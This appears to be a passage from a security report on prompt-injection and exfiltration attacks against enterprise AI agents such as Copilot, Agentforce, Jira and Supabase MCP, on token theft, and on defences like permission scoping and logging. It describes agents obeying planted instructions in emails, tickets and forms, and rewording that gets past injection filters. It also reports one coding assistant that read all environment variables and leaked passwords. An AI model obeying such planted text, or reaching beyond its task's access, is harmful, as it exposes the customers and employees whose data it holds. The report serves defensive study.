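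Most of the companies that found these flaws sell security products, including Zenity, Noma Security, Cato Networks and Varonis. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), a commentary on one of Zenity's reports, expresses an instinctive suspicion of such work because security companies often exaggerate to improve their own standing. It takes this report seriously because Microsoft's security team did. The vendor's response is useful evidence in the other cases too, because a vendor that fixes a flaw has usually reproduced it first and has no commercial reason to invent it.

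### An agent that used its builder's access

Zenity's researchers used Copilot Studio, Microsoft's product for building agents, to copy a customer-service agent that the consultancy McKinsey had built and Microsoft had shown on YouTube as an example of the product's use. McKinsey's agent read incoming emails, looked up missing details in customer databases and forwarded each request to the right member of staff. An outsider's emails got the copy to send out a file of account owners and then customer records, an attack that MITRE includes in its catalogue.

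Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* reports how much data the agent could send. The file had only about ten rows because the researchers had built a slimmed-down copy of the agent, but they found that the agent could send about 100 rows at a time. When they connected the copy to Salesforce, a widely used customer database, they received dozens of records, as many as would fit in one email. Zenity calls this exfiltrating the company's entire customer database, but exfiltrating a real one would take longer. If the furniture retailer had 50,000 customers and each email held 50 records, an adversary would need 1,000 emails, which someone might notice.

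An email started the agent, so no user had logged in. The builder of a Copilot Studio agent can let its tools use the builder's own credentials or make each user sign in. According to Microsoft's documentation, an agent that starts on a schedule or an event fails if an administrator forbids the builder's credentials, because nobody is there to sign in. The agent therefore almost certainly used credentials that its builder had stored, though the documentation describes a later version of the product than the one Zenity attacked. Whichever credentials it used, the agent could open records that the outsider had no right to see, which is the confused-deputy condition.

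User scoping would have prevented this theft, but only by stopping the agent from working. By default, Copilot Studio allows both the user's and the builder's credentials. According to a notice in HandsOnTek's *Microsoft Copilot Studio*, administrators would be able to block the builder's credentials from 19 September 2025. A later notice, reproduced by itelio, gives 25 August 2026 as the date of general availability. Administrators have to turn the block on themselves.

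As soon as it is turned on, every tool in every affected agent requires the user's own sign-in, and Microsoft advises administrators to warn people first. The block applies to a whole environment (a separate workspace for agents and their data) or to a group of environments. The retailer could therefore keep its overnight email agent in its own environment, using an account with as little access as possible, and block builders' credentials everywhere else. The agent on the internal page would then read only what the employee using it may read.

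Limiting where the agent could send messages would also have helped. McKinsey's agent forwarded requests to colleagues, so its email tool could have accepted only staff addresses, while ordinary software sent customers a fixed acknowledgement. Zenity recommends limiting which addresses can trigger the agent. This works better for an inbox that serves known business partners than for one that has to accept complaints from anybody.

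Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March, issued a fix on 24 April, rated the flaw critical and paid Zenity $8,000. The fix stopped the original emails from working, but Zenity's researchers concluded from their own tests that Microsoft had mainly added a filter that recognises injected instructions. They warned that an adversary could evade it by changing the wording, tone or language. Office 365 IT Pros expects attacks and fixes to continue for a long time, and suggests that companies let only a limited group build agents and review each agent before it is published.

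A company would also find it hard to tell whether anyone had used the flaw before the fix. Microsoft keeps records of Copilot interactions, but an administrator has to know what to look for. According to the Office 365 IT Pros commentary, a single record showing that 500 customers' details went to a foreign address would be very hard to find.

### Agents that read outsiders' text with an employee's rights

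ForcedLeak, an attack on Salesforce's Agentforce, also used text from an outsider to send customer records out of the company. Noma Security found that an adversary could put instructions into a public web form for sales enquiries, which saved them in the customer database. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) explains that Agentforce followed the instructions later, during an employee's normal work.

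This timing makes ForcedLeak more similar to the attacks on employees' agents than to Zenity's attack. It doesn't establish whose credentials the agent used, because an agent that an employee starts can still query the database through a service account. The choice of credentials might make little difference in practice. If every salesperson is allowed to open every customer record, an agent with one salesperson's permissions can reach as many customers' records as a service account can.

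The data left through a domain that was still on Salesforce's list of trusted addresses but had expired, so an outsider could have bought it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4. Salesforce had re-secured the domain and begun enforcing a list of trusted addresses for Agentforce's output by 8 September 2025, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Noma's findings became public on 25 September.

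Customers were also advised to check the enquiries already in their databases for unusual submissions. Planted text stays in the database until someone deletes it, even after a fix blocks the route used to send data out. If the retailer later gave the agent a new way to send data, an old enquiry could become dangerous again.

#### A support ticket in Jira

The Jira demonstration has more clearly defined permissions. Organisations use Atlassian's Jira Service Management to handle support tickets. In May 2025 Atlassian began offering an MCP connection, and on 19 June Cato Networks (2025) showed how an outsider could exploit it. The outsider submits a ticket that contains instructions. When an employee later uses an AI feature on the ticket, the agent carries out the instructions with the employee's privileges. It can write internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it, or change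 data in the internal system.

Cato calls this "living off AI", in which the employee unknowingly acts as a proxy for the outsider. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Warn of 'Living off AI' Attacks* describes the attack as a proof of concept. Cato attributes the risk to running untrusted input without isolating it, and in the same article promotes its own product for controlling AI tools. The advice to isolate untrusted text is still sound, and is consistent with the reasoning behind CaMeL and FIDES.

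User scoping wouldn't prevent this, because the employee is allowed to read the internal data. A filter on web addresses wouldn't help either, because the data never leaves Jira. The agent writes it in a ticket, and writing in tickets is part of its job. Tran-Truong and colleagues saw the same problem with their code-review agent, which could post a secret because it was allowed to post comments.

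Zenity attacked a similar setup with Cursor, a coding assistant that developers can connect to Jira. SecurityWeek reports that instructions in a malicious ticket could make the assistant gather credentials and send them to the attacker. Zenity found hundreds of organisations that automatically turn every incoming email into a ticket, where an outsider then needs only an email address to get text to a developer's agent. The developer's credentials may give access to systems that the ticket software can't reach.

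#### A database key with no limits

Supabase is a company that hosts databases. In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how its MCP server could leak private data, using a support system that it had designed for the purpose. Pomerium sets out what each participant in the scenario was allowed to do:

| Participant | Rights in the database |
|---|---|
| Customer | Create their own ticket and messages |
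| Support employee | Read and answer tickets, with no access to sensitive tables |
| Developer's coding agent | Run any query on any table |

A customer puts instructions in a ticket message. When a developer asks a coding agent to show the latest ticket, the agent reads the message, fetches private data and writes that data into the ticket. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) describes the same attack, with the data returning to a text field that the customer can see.

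The database's row-level security limited the customer and the support employee as intended. But the agent connected with a key designed to bypass row-level security. Pomerium points out that the agent violated no database permissions.

Pomerium also calls this a confused deputy, which is true if the customer counts as the caller. Siu and colleagues' condition instead compares the agent's permissions with those of the user it is working for, in this case the developer. A developer who holds the same key as the agent is allowed to run the same queries, so the condition isn't met. Checking that the developer was authorised would not have stopped the attack.

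However, narrower permissions would have made a large difference. The support employee's role would have let the agent read the ticket but not the sensitive tables. With read-only access, the agent could still have fetched the private data, but it could not have written it where the customer would see it. *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database* (Willison, 2025) describes the danger as a "lethal trifecta" of private data, exposure to malicious instructions and a way to send data out. Here a single MCP server supplied all three. Because the developer only wanted to see a ticket, changing the key could have removed one of them without affecting the task.

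The scenario was constructed, but Supabase says a customer could create it by combining its default MCP server with Cursor. Its engineers said they were working on tokens that would limit which services a model can use and whether it can write data, along with clearer warnings and a detector for injected instructions. The token limits are the most promising because they restrict the agent even when it follows a malicious instruction. However, they would protect only developers who choose a narrow token, and a developer in a hurry may prefer one that works for everything.

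### Assistants limited to their user's permissions

In a 2024 case from MITRE's catalogue, Slack AI read only what its user could read, but it followed instructions in a message that a researcher had posted in a public channel. The researcher needed an account in the same workspace, whereas later attacks on Microsoft's assistant worked from outside the company.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions from an employee's emails, chats, calendar and files. In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, published EchoLeak, an attack in which a single email could make Copilot send out data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack could extract anything in Copilot's context without relying on specific user behaviour. Aim called it the first zero-click flaw in an AI service, meaning that the victim didn't have to open the email or click anything. According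 to SiliconANGLE (2025), data such as internal memos, strategic documents and personal identifiers could leak with no visible sign to users or administrators.

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, registered it as CVE-2025-32711 in the public list of software flaws, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft as saying, more firmly, that attackers did not access sensitive user data. According to its headline, the exposure came from Copilot's default configuration, so a company could be vulnerable without making a mistake of its own.

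#### Links that start a search

SearchLeak, which Varonis disclosed on 15 June 2026, required one click from the victim. The adversary sent the victim a specially written link to Microsoft 365's own search page. When the victim clicked it, Copilot searched their mailbox, calendar and files, then sent selected results out in a request for an image. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details, private company files and one-time login codes as data the attack could expose. An adversary who already has the password to another account could use a stolen code to log in to it before the code expires.

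The adversary's request arrived through the user's own search, so there was no planted document for the system to mark as untrusted. The link also pointed to a genuine Microsoft address, which made phishing filters less likely to flag it, according to eSecurity Planet's *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Employees who check where a link leads would have found nothing wrong either.

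Microsoft fixed the flaw, CVE-2026-42824, before Varonis published it. Microsoft rated it critical, but The Next Web found a severity score of 6.5 in both Microsoft's record and the US National Vulnerability Database, while another report gave 7.5. The score was lowered because the victim has to click a link. That makes sense for an attack on one chosen person, who may not click, but less so when an adversary sends the link to 1,000 employees and needs only one of them to click.

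The Next Web also describes Reprompt, an earlier Varonis attack that used the same one-click technique on the consumer version of Copilot. Varonis reported it in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. SearchLeak then worked on the enterprise version, despite the additional protections that companies pay for.

Varonis followed it with CoSnitch, an attack on Microsoft Copilot that combined malicious links with changes to Copilot's persistent memory, which keeps information between conversations. According to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* (August 2026), the researchers learned how to attack Copilot partly by asking it about itself. Zenity carried out the same discovery step by email. Microsoft patched the flaw, CVE-2026-24301, on its own servers.

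An adversary who alters an assistant's memory can continue the theft in later conversations. If the retailer's head of customer service clicked such a link on Monday, an instruction in the assistant's memory could still affect an answer on Thursday. After such an attack, an administrator should delete the message with the link and also clear the assistant's memory.

#### Three more ways out of Copilot

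Cato bought Aim Security in September 2025, and the team behind EchoLeak returned to Copilot the following year. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026), published on 3 December, described three more attacks that began with an email. The victim didn't have to open it. The next time the victim asked Copilot an ordinary work question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with other material and follow the instructions in it. The attacks were zero-click, but they depended on the victim using Copilot and on Copilot retrieving the email.

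Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, gives the way out and the date of the fix for each attack:

| How the data left | Fixed |
|---|---|
| Code that Copilot ran in a sandbox, a closed environment that should have had no network access | 17 September 2026 |
| A link in a document that Copilot created, which Microsoft's background processing later accessed | 11 November 2026 |
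| The address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service fetched | 15 November 2026 |

Microsoft rated the sandbox flaw critical, with a severity score of 8.6. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) draws software builders' attention to this flaw because Microsoft's documented block on outgoing traffic failed. A single successful demonstration is enough to disprove the assurance that code inside the sandbox couldn't reach the network, though it can't show how often the sandbox would leak.

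Cato reported the flaws between 29 July and 20 August. The image route therefore stayed open for 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learned of it, and the sandbox route for 28 to 50 days. Cato knows of no exploitation, but this is weaker evidence than Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak, because Microsoft can examine activity across all customers of its service and Cato can't.

None of the three ways out looks like a messaging tool. A builder trying to limit where data can go would think of the email tool first, and might overlook an image the user's browser loads or a link another service opens hours later. FIDES checks the recipients of each tool call, but this check covers only the routes the builder has connected to it. Copilot gained new abilities after EchoLeak, and Faisal observes that displaying images, writing files and running code each became another way for data to leave.

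### What user scoping changed

The attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot did not bypass user-scoped permissions. Collab365's *SearchLeak puts Copilot review habits under new pressure* describes the content at risk as what the user could access. An adversary who reached one employee's Copilot got that employee's emails and files, but would have needed a separate attack to get a colleague's private mail.

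None of these attacks had to bypass the permissions. They show that an adversary can collect valuable data without doing so, but not how well the permissions would resist an attempt. An employee's mailbox contains contracts, customer complaints, salary letters and login codes, and the adversary can choose which employee to email. An email to the retailer's finance director would put far more data at risk than one to a temporary warehouse worker.

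Like the attacks on Copilot, the Jira attack was limited to what one employee could do. The Supabase agent also nominally worked for one person, but that person's key gave access to every table. Both agents can correctly be called "user-scoped", but the term hides most of the difference in risk. A more useful measure is how many records the user's account can open compared with how many the job requires.

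| Agent | What an adversary could reach | Effect of limiting the agent to its user | Effect of limiting it to the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Studio agent | Whatever its stored credentials opened | The agent stops, because it has no user | Could leave only the record of the customer who wrote |
| Jira agent | Whatever the employee could open | None, since the limit already applies | Could leave only the ticket and related records |
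| Supabase coding agent | Every table | None for a developer with full access | Could leave only the tickets |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | The employee's own emails and files | None, since the limit already applies | Depends on the question, which may need a wide search |

Limiting access by task helps Microsoft 365 Copilot least because employees use it to find things when they don't know where to look. The other agents mostly handled one ticket or one customer at a time, so their builders could have narrowed each agent's access before the model read any outside text.

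A company whose assistant must search widely can still reduce what each employee can open. Collab365's *SearchLeak pushes Copilot permission cleanup up the list* explains that many small administration teams had planned to clean up permissions after introducing Copilot. They knew about document libraries shared with too many people, abandoned project sites and old links for outsiders, but these often did little harm while nobody searched for them. Copilot searches them whenever they match a question. An attack such as SearchLeak could then take a payroll file through a warehouse worker's account because someone once shared its folder with the whole company.

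Removing unnecessary sharing also reduces the risk from flaws that nobody has found yet. Companies couldn't have blocked the ReLeak attacks specifically in August 2026, because they didn't know about them, but a company that had already removed half of its unnecessary sharing would have had less data at risk.

### What the vendors fixed

The vendors responded differently, and some repairs are more durable than others. For Copilot Studio, Microsoft apparently improved its detection of malicious text. Cato later found that Microsoft's protections against injected instructions blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. This supports Zenity's warning that blocking known attacks leaves room for new ones, but it doesn't prove that the Copilot Studio fix has failed, because the products and filters differ.

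Salesforce instead restricted where data could be sent. A list of trusted addresses is more reliable than a text filter because it works the same way however the adversary words the instruction. But the original flaw was also in such a list, which included an expired address. Someone has to review the list as suppliers close and domains lapse, and remove addresses the company no longer controls. The retailer's list of approved addresses would need the same review.

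Microsoft closed each ReLeak route on its servers, so customers didn't have to install anything. Every customer gets such a fix quickly once Microsoft has written it, but none can apply one sooner. Two of the three entries in the public list of flaws were still empty when Faisal wrote about them on 5 December, weeks after the last repair, so a security team relying on the list to learn about new risks would have found little there.

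A year after EchoLeak, Cato judged that "too little progress has been made". Cato has products to sell, but the dates support at least part of its complaint. Microsoft fixed one email-borne attack on Copilot in 2025, and in 2026 the team behind that attack could again extract data with an email that nobody had opened.

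## Incidents and surveys of exposed systems

Researchers have repeatedly taken data by manipulating commercial assistants, but there is much less public evidence of criminals doing the same. In the best-documented thefts, attackers stole credentials that an AI service held or hid malicious code among its tools, and they rarely needed to prompt the model.

### ATLAS's maturity ratings

Since September 2025, MITRE has rated each technique in ATLAS by the strength of the evidence behind it. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) gives three levels, shown here with examples from the catalogue's July 2026 release:

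| Rating | Evidence required | Examples in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | The technique worked in a research or academic setting | Poisoning a data source that an agent's tool reads |
| Demonstrated | It worked in a red-team exercise or a demonstration on a realistic system | "Data from AI Services" and both its forms; collecting passwords from RAG databases |
| Realized | An adversary used it in a real incident | Exfiltration through an agent's tools; hiding commands to malware in an AI service's traffic |

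A single real incident is enough for the top rating, so the ratings don't show how common a technique is. Criminals may also have used a technique that is rated Demonstrated. According to Cunningham (2026), who manages research at MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense, the catalogue now has a filter for these ratings, which a security team could use to start with attacks that have already happened.

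Exfiltration has a higher rating than collection, although an adversary normally has to collect data before sending it out. The ratings are compatible because MITRE's entry on exfiltration also covers malicious tools. Such a tool can copy whatever the user deliberately gives it, without anyone prompting the agent to gather data.

The main public cases differ in who obtained the data and in what the AI service contributed:

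| Case | Date | Who obtained data, or could have | What the AI service contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift | August 2025 | Criminals | Tokens that opened customers' systems |
| Nx packages | August 2025 | Criminals | Coding assistants that searched for secrets |
| Postmark MCP package | September 2025 | The package's publisher | A tool that copied outgoing email |
| Asana's MCP server | May–June 2025 | Other customers | A fault in the separation between organisations |
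| Copilot and confidential emails | Early 2026 | Copilot's own users | Summaries that ignored confidentiality labels |
| McKinsey's Lilli | Early 2026 | Researchers | A database behind the assistant |
| OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts | July 2026 | Researchers | Access to the accounts |

### Stolen tokens at Salesloft Drift

Drift is an AI chat agent from Salesloft, a company that sells software for sales teams. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce by giving it OAuth tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* how attackers obtained those tokens and used them from 8 August 2025 or earlier until at least 18 August. Google, where the investigators work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organisations that might have been affected.

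The attackers queried Salesforce directly instead of questioning the chat agent. They first counted the accounts, sales opportunities, users and support cases in each customer's database. They then exported the records in bulk and searched them for passwords and for keys to other systems, such as Amazon's cloud. Google's investigators think these credentials were the main aim. Support cases are a good place to look for them because people sometimes paste passwords into requests for help.

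In one query, the attackers requested up to 10,000 support cases. An adversary who got four passages per answer from a RAG system would need at least 2,500 questions to collect that many passages. The attackers faced no refusals, output guards or injection detectors, because those protections act on a model and no model was involved. Only the permissions attached to the tokens limited what they could take.

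The campaign allows a rough comparison of broad and narrow permissions. The stolen Salesforce tokens gave access to records about a company's customers in general. The attackers also stole tokens for Drift's email connection and used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Those tokens gave access only to accounts specifically connected to Drift, so the attackers couldn't use them to read mail in other accounts on the same company domain.

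Until Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's tokens on 20 August, the attackers needed neither a password nor a second login factor. Rapid7's *Safeguarding Salesforce* (2025) explains that abuse of such tokens is especially hard to detect because Salesforce trusts them. If the furniture retailer rents a chat agent from another company, that company's security matters as much as the model's behaviour. The retailer can limit the damage from a breach by giving the agent a token that lets it read orders but not the text of old support messages.

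Other software around a model can hold even more credentials. Darktrace, a security company, warns about AI gateways, which pass requests to several models and keep credentials, model access and cloud permissions in one place. The intrusion it investigated was linked to cryptocurrency mining, which uses the victim's computers and may not involve reading the documents. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an intruder whose AI agents searched a victim's code and took master keys to its cloud AI infrastructure. Someone with such keys could probably read a RAG database's files without sending the service any questions.

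### Malicious code among the tools

The Nx attack comes closest to MITRE's collection technique, because the adversary prompted the victims' AI. On 26 August 2025, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a popular set of programs for building software. When a developer installed one, the malware looked for AI coding assistants on the computer and prompted them to search the disk for files likely to contain passwords, keys or cryptocurrency wallets. It then uploaded the results to a public page under the developer's account on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

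User-scoped permissions couldn't have helped, because the malware ran with the developer's permissions and could already open every file that the assistant could. The malware used the assistants only to help decide which files were worth taking. Many coding assistants ask the developer before taking a risky step, but the malware started them with those confirmation requests turned off. A company can prevent that only if its settings override the options a program chooses when it starts the assistant.

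Attackers can also use their own model to sort stolen files, as Help Net Security's *Attackers turn to AI for help identifying files worth stealing* reports. An intruder could therefore still do this quickly even if the retailer removed every assistant from its computers.

Companies use Postmark to send email from their software, such as receipts and password resets. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that a package posing as Postmark's MCP server had started adding a hidden recipient to every email it sent. The attack involved no prompt. Earlier versions of the package had worked as advertised, so a developer who tested one before adopting it would have found nothing wrong.

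Under MITRE's definition, this is exfiltration through an agent's tool, although the agent did nothing unusual. If the retailer had used the package, the agent would have written a correct reply to the right customer, and a check on the recipient would have passed. The tool added the second address afterwards, in its own code. Systems such as FIDES check a call before the tool runs, so they rely on the tool to do what the call specifies. The extra recipient would probably have been easiest to notice in the email provider's delivery records. Pinning each package's version and reviewing changes before an update would also have given the retailer a chance to find the new line of code.

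### Have intruders questioned a victim's assistant?

An intruder with a stolen account could ask the victim's AI assistant to find valuable documents. According to Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026), intruders used to search folders and mailboxes one at a time, but can now get a summary of the relevant material with a single request to Copilot. Varonis, which sells software for reducing permissions, doesn't cite a case of an intruder doing this.

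Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) presents the same risk as less alarming, because the intruder must first compromise an account with a Copilot licence. A company that has let this happen probably has other weaknesses that an attacker can exploit without using Copilot.

The two positions are compatible. Copilot doesn't let a stolen account open more documents, but it shortens the search. In the invented organisation, an intruder would need 333 hours to go through an employee's 20,000 documents at one minute each. Copilot could pick out the ones about payments in seconds.

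The time an AI assistant saves matters less to an intruder who copies everything. Since May 2026, Microsoft (2026) has tracked intrusions that begin with deceptive messages and false websites. The attackers add their own login methods to the victims' accounts, download files from SharePoint and OneDrive, and collect email through the interfaces that ordinary programs use. Microsoft considers the pattern consistent with automated collection. These attackers can sort the files later on their own machines. An assistant would be more useful to an intruder who has only a few minutes in an account, or who wants to avoid a bulk download that could raise an alarm.

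Many intruders could try it. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой* ("ChatGPT has become a corporate leak"), reports that accounts for AI services from 80,000 organisations have appeared in stealer logs, which are files of saved passwords and session data that malware sends to its operators. The figure comes from a sample by the security company SOCRadar and counts organisations with exposed accounts, not data thefts. Some of the logins may no longer work, and some of the accounts may have no company data connected to them.

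Antipov adds that changing the password may not remove an outsider from a session that is already open. If malware infects an employee's computer at the retailer, an administrator should also end every open session on that employee's AI accounts and disconnect the apps linked to them.

### Failures without an adversary

Some exposures happened without an attack. Asana, the work-management software company, launched an MCP server in May 2025. In June it found a fault that could have let users see data belonging to other organisations, took the server offline and informed about 1,000 customers. The permission rules were sound in principle, but the software didn't apply them correctly. Every new connector is another place where permission checks can fail, even if the company's main product has applied them correctly for years.

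In early 2026, Microsoft confirmed that Copilot was summarising emails that carried a confidentiality label. According to Cyberoo, a security company, Copilot's search should have respected these labels and the company's data loss prevention rules, but didn't. Microsoft said that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. User scoping still worked, but the protection meant to keep certain emails out of Copilot failed. If text planted by an attacker had reached Copilot during that time, those emails would have been among the material Copilot could send out.

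Udinmwen (2026), in *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords*, describes a coding assistant that couldn't find its settings during a routine code review. It instead read all the environment variables on the computer, where programs often keep their passwords, and leaked some that were in use. The example comes from a security vendor's data, so it shows that such a leak can happen but not how often. The assistant had the developer's permissions but needed almost none of them for the review. Per-task permission limits are meant to prevent such excess access.

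### Intrusions that researchers carried out

The security start-up CodeWall reported in March 2026 that its software agent had broken into the database behind Lilli, the assistant that McKinsey's consultants use to search the firm's knowledge. The agent used SQL injection, a database attack that predates AI assistants. McKinsey fixed the flaw and said its investigation had found no evidence that anyone had accessed confidential client information. The attack bypassed the assistant, so rules about which consultant may ask about which client could not have stopped it.

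On 25 July 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron combined two critical flaws to compromise the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees, according to Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026). CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* (2026) reports that they used Anthropic's Claude and needed less than 72 hours. A criminal with the same access could have used any company apps those employees had connected.

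Although neither case is evidence of crime, both show that ordinary flaws in websites and databases can still expose an AI service's data, and that AI has made such flaws quicker to find.

### Surveys of open servers

Internet scans count the systems that a stranger could reach without stolen credentials. In July 2025, the security company Trend Micro found 492 MCP servers on the open internet that neither checked who was connecting nor encrypted the traffic. That month, another company, Knostic, found 1,862 MCP servers. It checked 119 of them by hand, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring a login.

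If those 119 servers were a random sample, more than 97% of the rest were probably open too. But a server that lists its tools doesn't necessarily expose company data. Some of the servers may have been experiments, and others may have offered only public information. Both scans date from the protocol's first year, when far fewer organisations used it. The scans do confirm that many builders skipped authorization, which the protocol leaves optional.

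Open vector databases are a more direct risk, because a stranger can read the passages without first getting a model to reveal them. In August 2024 the security company Legit Security reported finding about 30 that appeared to hold private or corporate data, including email conversations. Attackers search for open databases. Help Net Security describes a criminal group whose software targets Redis and Elasticsearch, two general-purpose systems that can also serve as the search engine for a RAG service. In one case the group found cloud credentials in an exposed Redis database and used them to search the victim's cloud for more.

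Companies that supply models can also expose customers' data. *Researchers fed AI 2 million secrets. Strangers used them* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) summarises a test by the industrial security company Dragos. Between July and November 2026, Dragos sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each contained unique web addresses and canary credentials, which are false logins that raise an alarm when somebody tries them. Third parties visited the addresses and used the credentials. Dragos reports evidence that attackers had compromised some providers and that companies reselling access to models had read customers' prompts without permission.

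If the retailer rents its model from a careless reseller, the reseller could read every passage the RAG system puts in a prompt, no matter which customer or employee asked. Permission checks limit what goes into each prompt but not who handles it afterwards. The summary gives no breakdown by provider, so it is a better argument for choosing a provider carefully than for avoiding outside models.

### How oversharing weakens user scoping

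User-scoped permissions protect data only to the extent that they are narrow. Varonis' 2019 *Global Data Risk Report* covered files at 785 organisations. On average, every employee could open 22% of the folders, and in 53% of the organisations more than 1,000 sensitive files were open to everyone. The organisations chose to be assessed by Varonis, which sells the remedy, so they may have had worse problems than most. The figures also predate today's AI assistants. A 2026 Varonis article describes the same pattern in Microsoft 365, including sites that anyone in an organisation can open, but gives no new numbers.

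The effect on an adversary's reach is easy to estimate. If an organisation has *N* documents, replacing a service account that opens them all with the permissions of user *u* divides the reach by

*N* / |*P*(*u*)|

In the invented organisation, an employee may read 20,000 of 1,000,000 documents, so user scoping cuts the number within reach by a factor of 50. If 22% of the documents were open to all staff, each employee could read at least 220,000, and the factor would fall to about 4.5 or less. A thief with a temporary warehouse worker's account could then read nearly as many documents as one with a manager's account, missing only those that only the manager can open.

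Varonis reports that people never use most of this access, so a company could remove much of it with little disruption before an assistant makes the data searchable.

### Why public counts are unreliable

Stolen data doesn't disappear from the victim's systems, so a company may never learn of a theft. Theft through an assistant is especially easy to miss because the thief's questions look like ordinary work. An employee in the finance department and a thief using that employee's account might both ask for this quarter's unpaid invoices. Varonis points out that a few Copilot queries also replace dozens of separate file openings, so alarms designed for the older pattern may not go off.

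Investigators are still learning how to examine these systems. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Microsoft Publishes AI Incident Response Playbook* (2026) calls the forensic examination of AI systems a gap in companies' abilities. Microsoft published its guidance on the subject in June 2026, after many companies had used assistants for years.

Public collections of incidents can also overcount. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents and hazards. According to the AI-generated summary in its entry *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (2026), the flaw "allowed attackers" to steal emails and login codes. That attack was Varonis' own demonstration, so a reader who counted the entry as a theft would be wrong.

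Many counts cover attacks carried out with AI, whereas theft through an AI service is an attack on the victim's AI. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 attacks between January 2023 and 17 November 2026 in which the attackers used AI, or probably did. Reports rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of attacks on computer systems in general, has also begun to cover attacks carried out with AI. Its October release added an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

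The list is still useful for judging how good the public record is. Its compilers consider AI use confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases, and only 57 cases have reports from two or more independent publishers. They warn that the counts reflect what people noticed and wrote up rather than what happened. Thefts through a company's own assistant are probably even less well documented, since the victim may be the only one with the logs.

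### What logs would reveal

After the Drift thefts, companies could check what they had lost because Salesforce had kept records. The attackers deleted their query jobs, but this didn't affect the logs. Google's investigators told companies to look for unusual activity by Drift's connection user, logins by the Drift application and the text of the queries it had run. The retailer would need similar records for its own agent, and each kind of attack leaves its traces in a different place:

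| Attack | Where traces would appear | What would look unusual |
|---|---|---|
| Direct questions in the website chat | Identifiers of the passages each session retrieved | One account working through every subject in the store |
| Stolen employee account | Logins and the assistant's queries | A new device, followed by questions outside the employee's job |
| Planted email | The message that started the task, with every tool call after it | A complaint about one order that leads to a search of all customers |
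| Stolen agent token | The customer database's own logs | Queries from an unfamiliar address that match no task in the agent's log |
| Malicious tool | The email provider's delivery records | A recipient who doesn't appear in the agent's call |

A chat transcript alone would miss most of these, because it contains the question and the answer but not the passages the model read and left out of its answer, or the tool calls that a planted instruction caused. A useful log links each retrieval and tool call to the person, the agent and the event that started the task. It can store passage identifiers instead of the text, since attackers could steal any confidential text kept in the log.

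Security Arsenal (2026) offers an experimental rule for detecting attacks such as SearchLeak. It flags large numbers of searches, views or downloads by Copilot in SharePoint or Exchange within five minutes. Copilot is designed to search widely, so the rule can also flag normal use. If the retailer's staff asked 2,000 questions a day and the rule wrongly flagged 0.5% of them, someone would have to examine ten false alarms every day. An attacker could also avoid the rule by spreading the questions over a week. Comparing each employee with their own past behaviour should work better than one limit for everyone, but it needs weeks of records first.

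Canary credentials produce fewer false alarms. The retailer could put a document with a false database password in its RAG store, on a subject that nobody has reason to ask about. An employee's search might retrieve it by accident, but an honest employee is unlikely to try the password. The alarm would detect thieves who look for credentials, as the Drift attackers did, but miss those who want only customers' addresses. It would also come after the theft, when the retailer would mainly need to find out what else the thief took.

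The company can answer that question only if it still has its logs. Google disclosed on 28 August 2025 that attackers had read some customers' email on 9 August, 19 days earlier. A company that deleted its logs after two weeks would no longer have had the records from 9 August.
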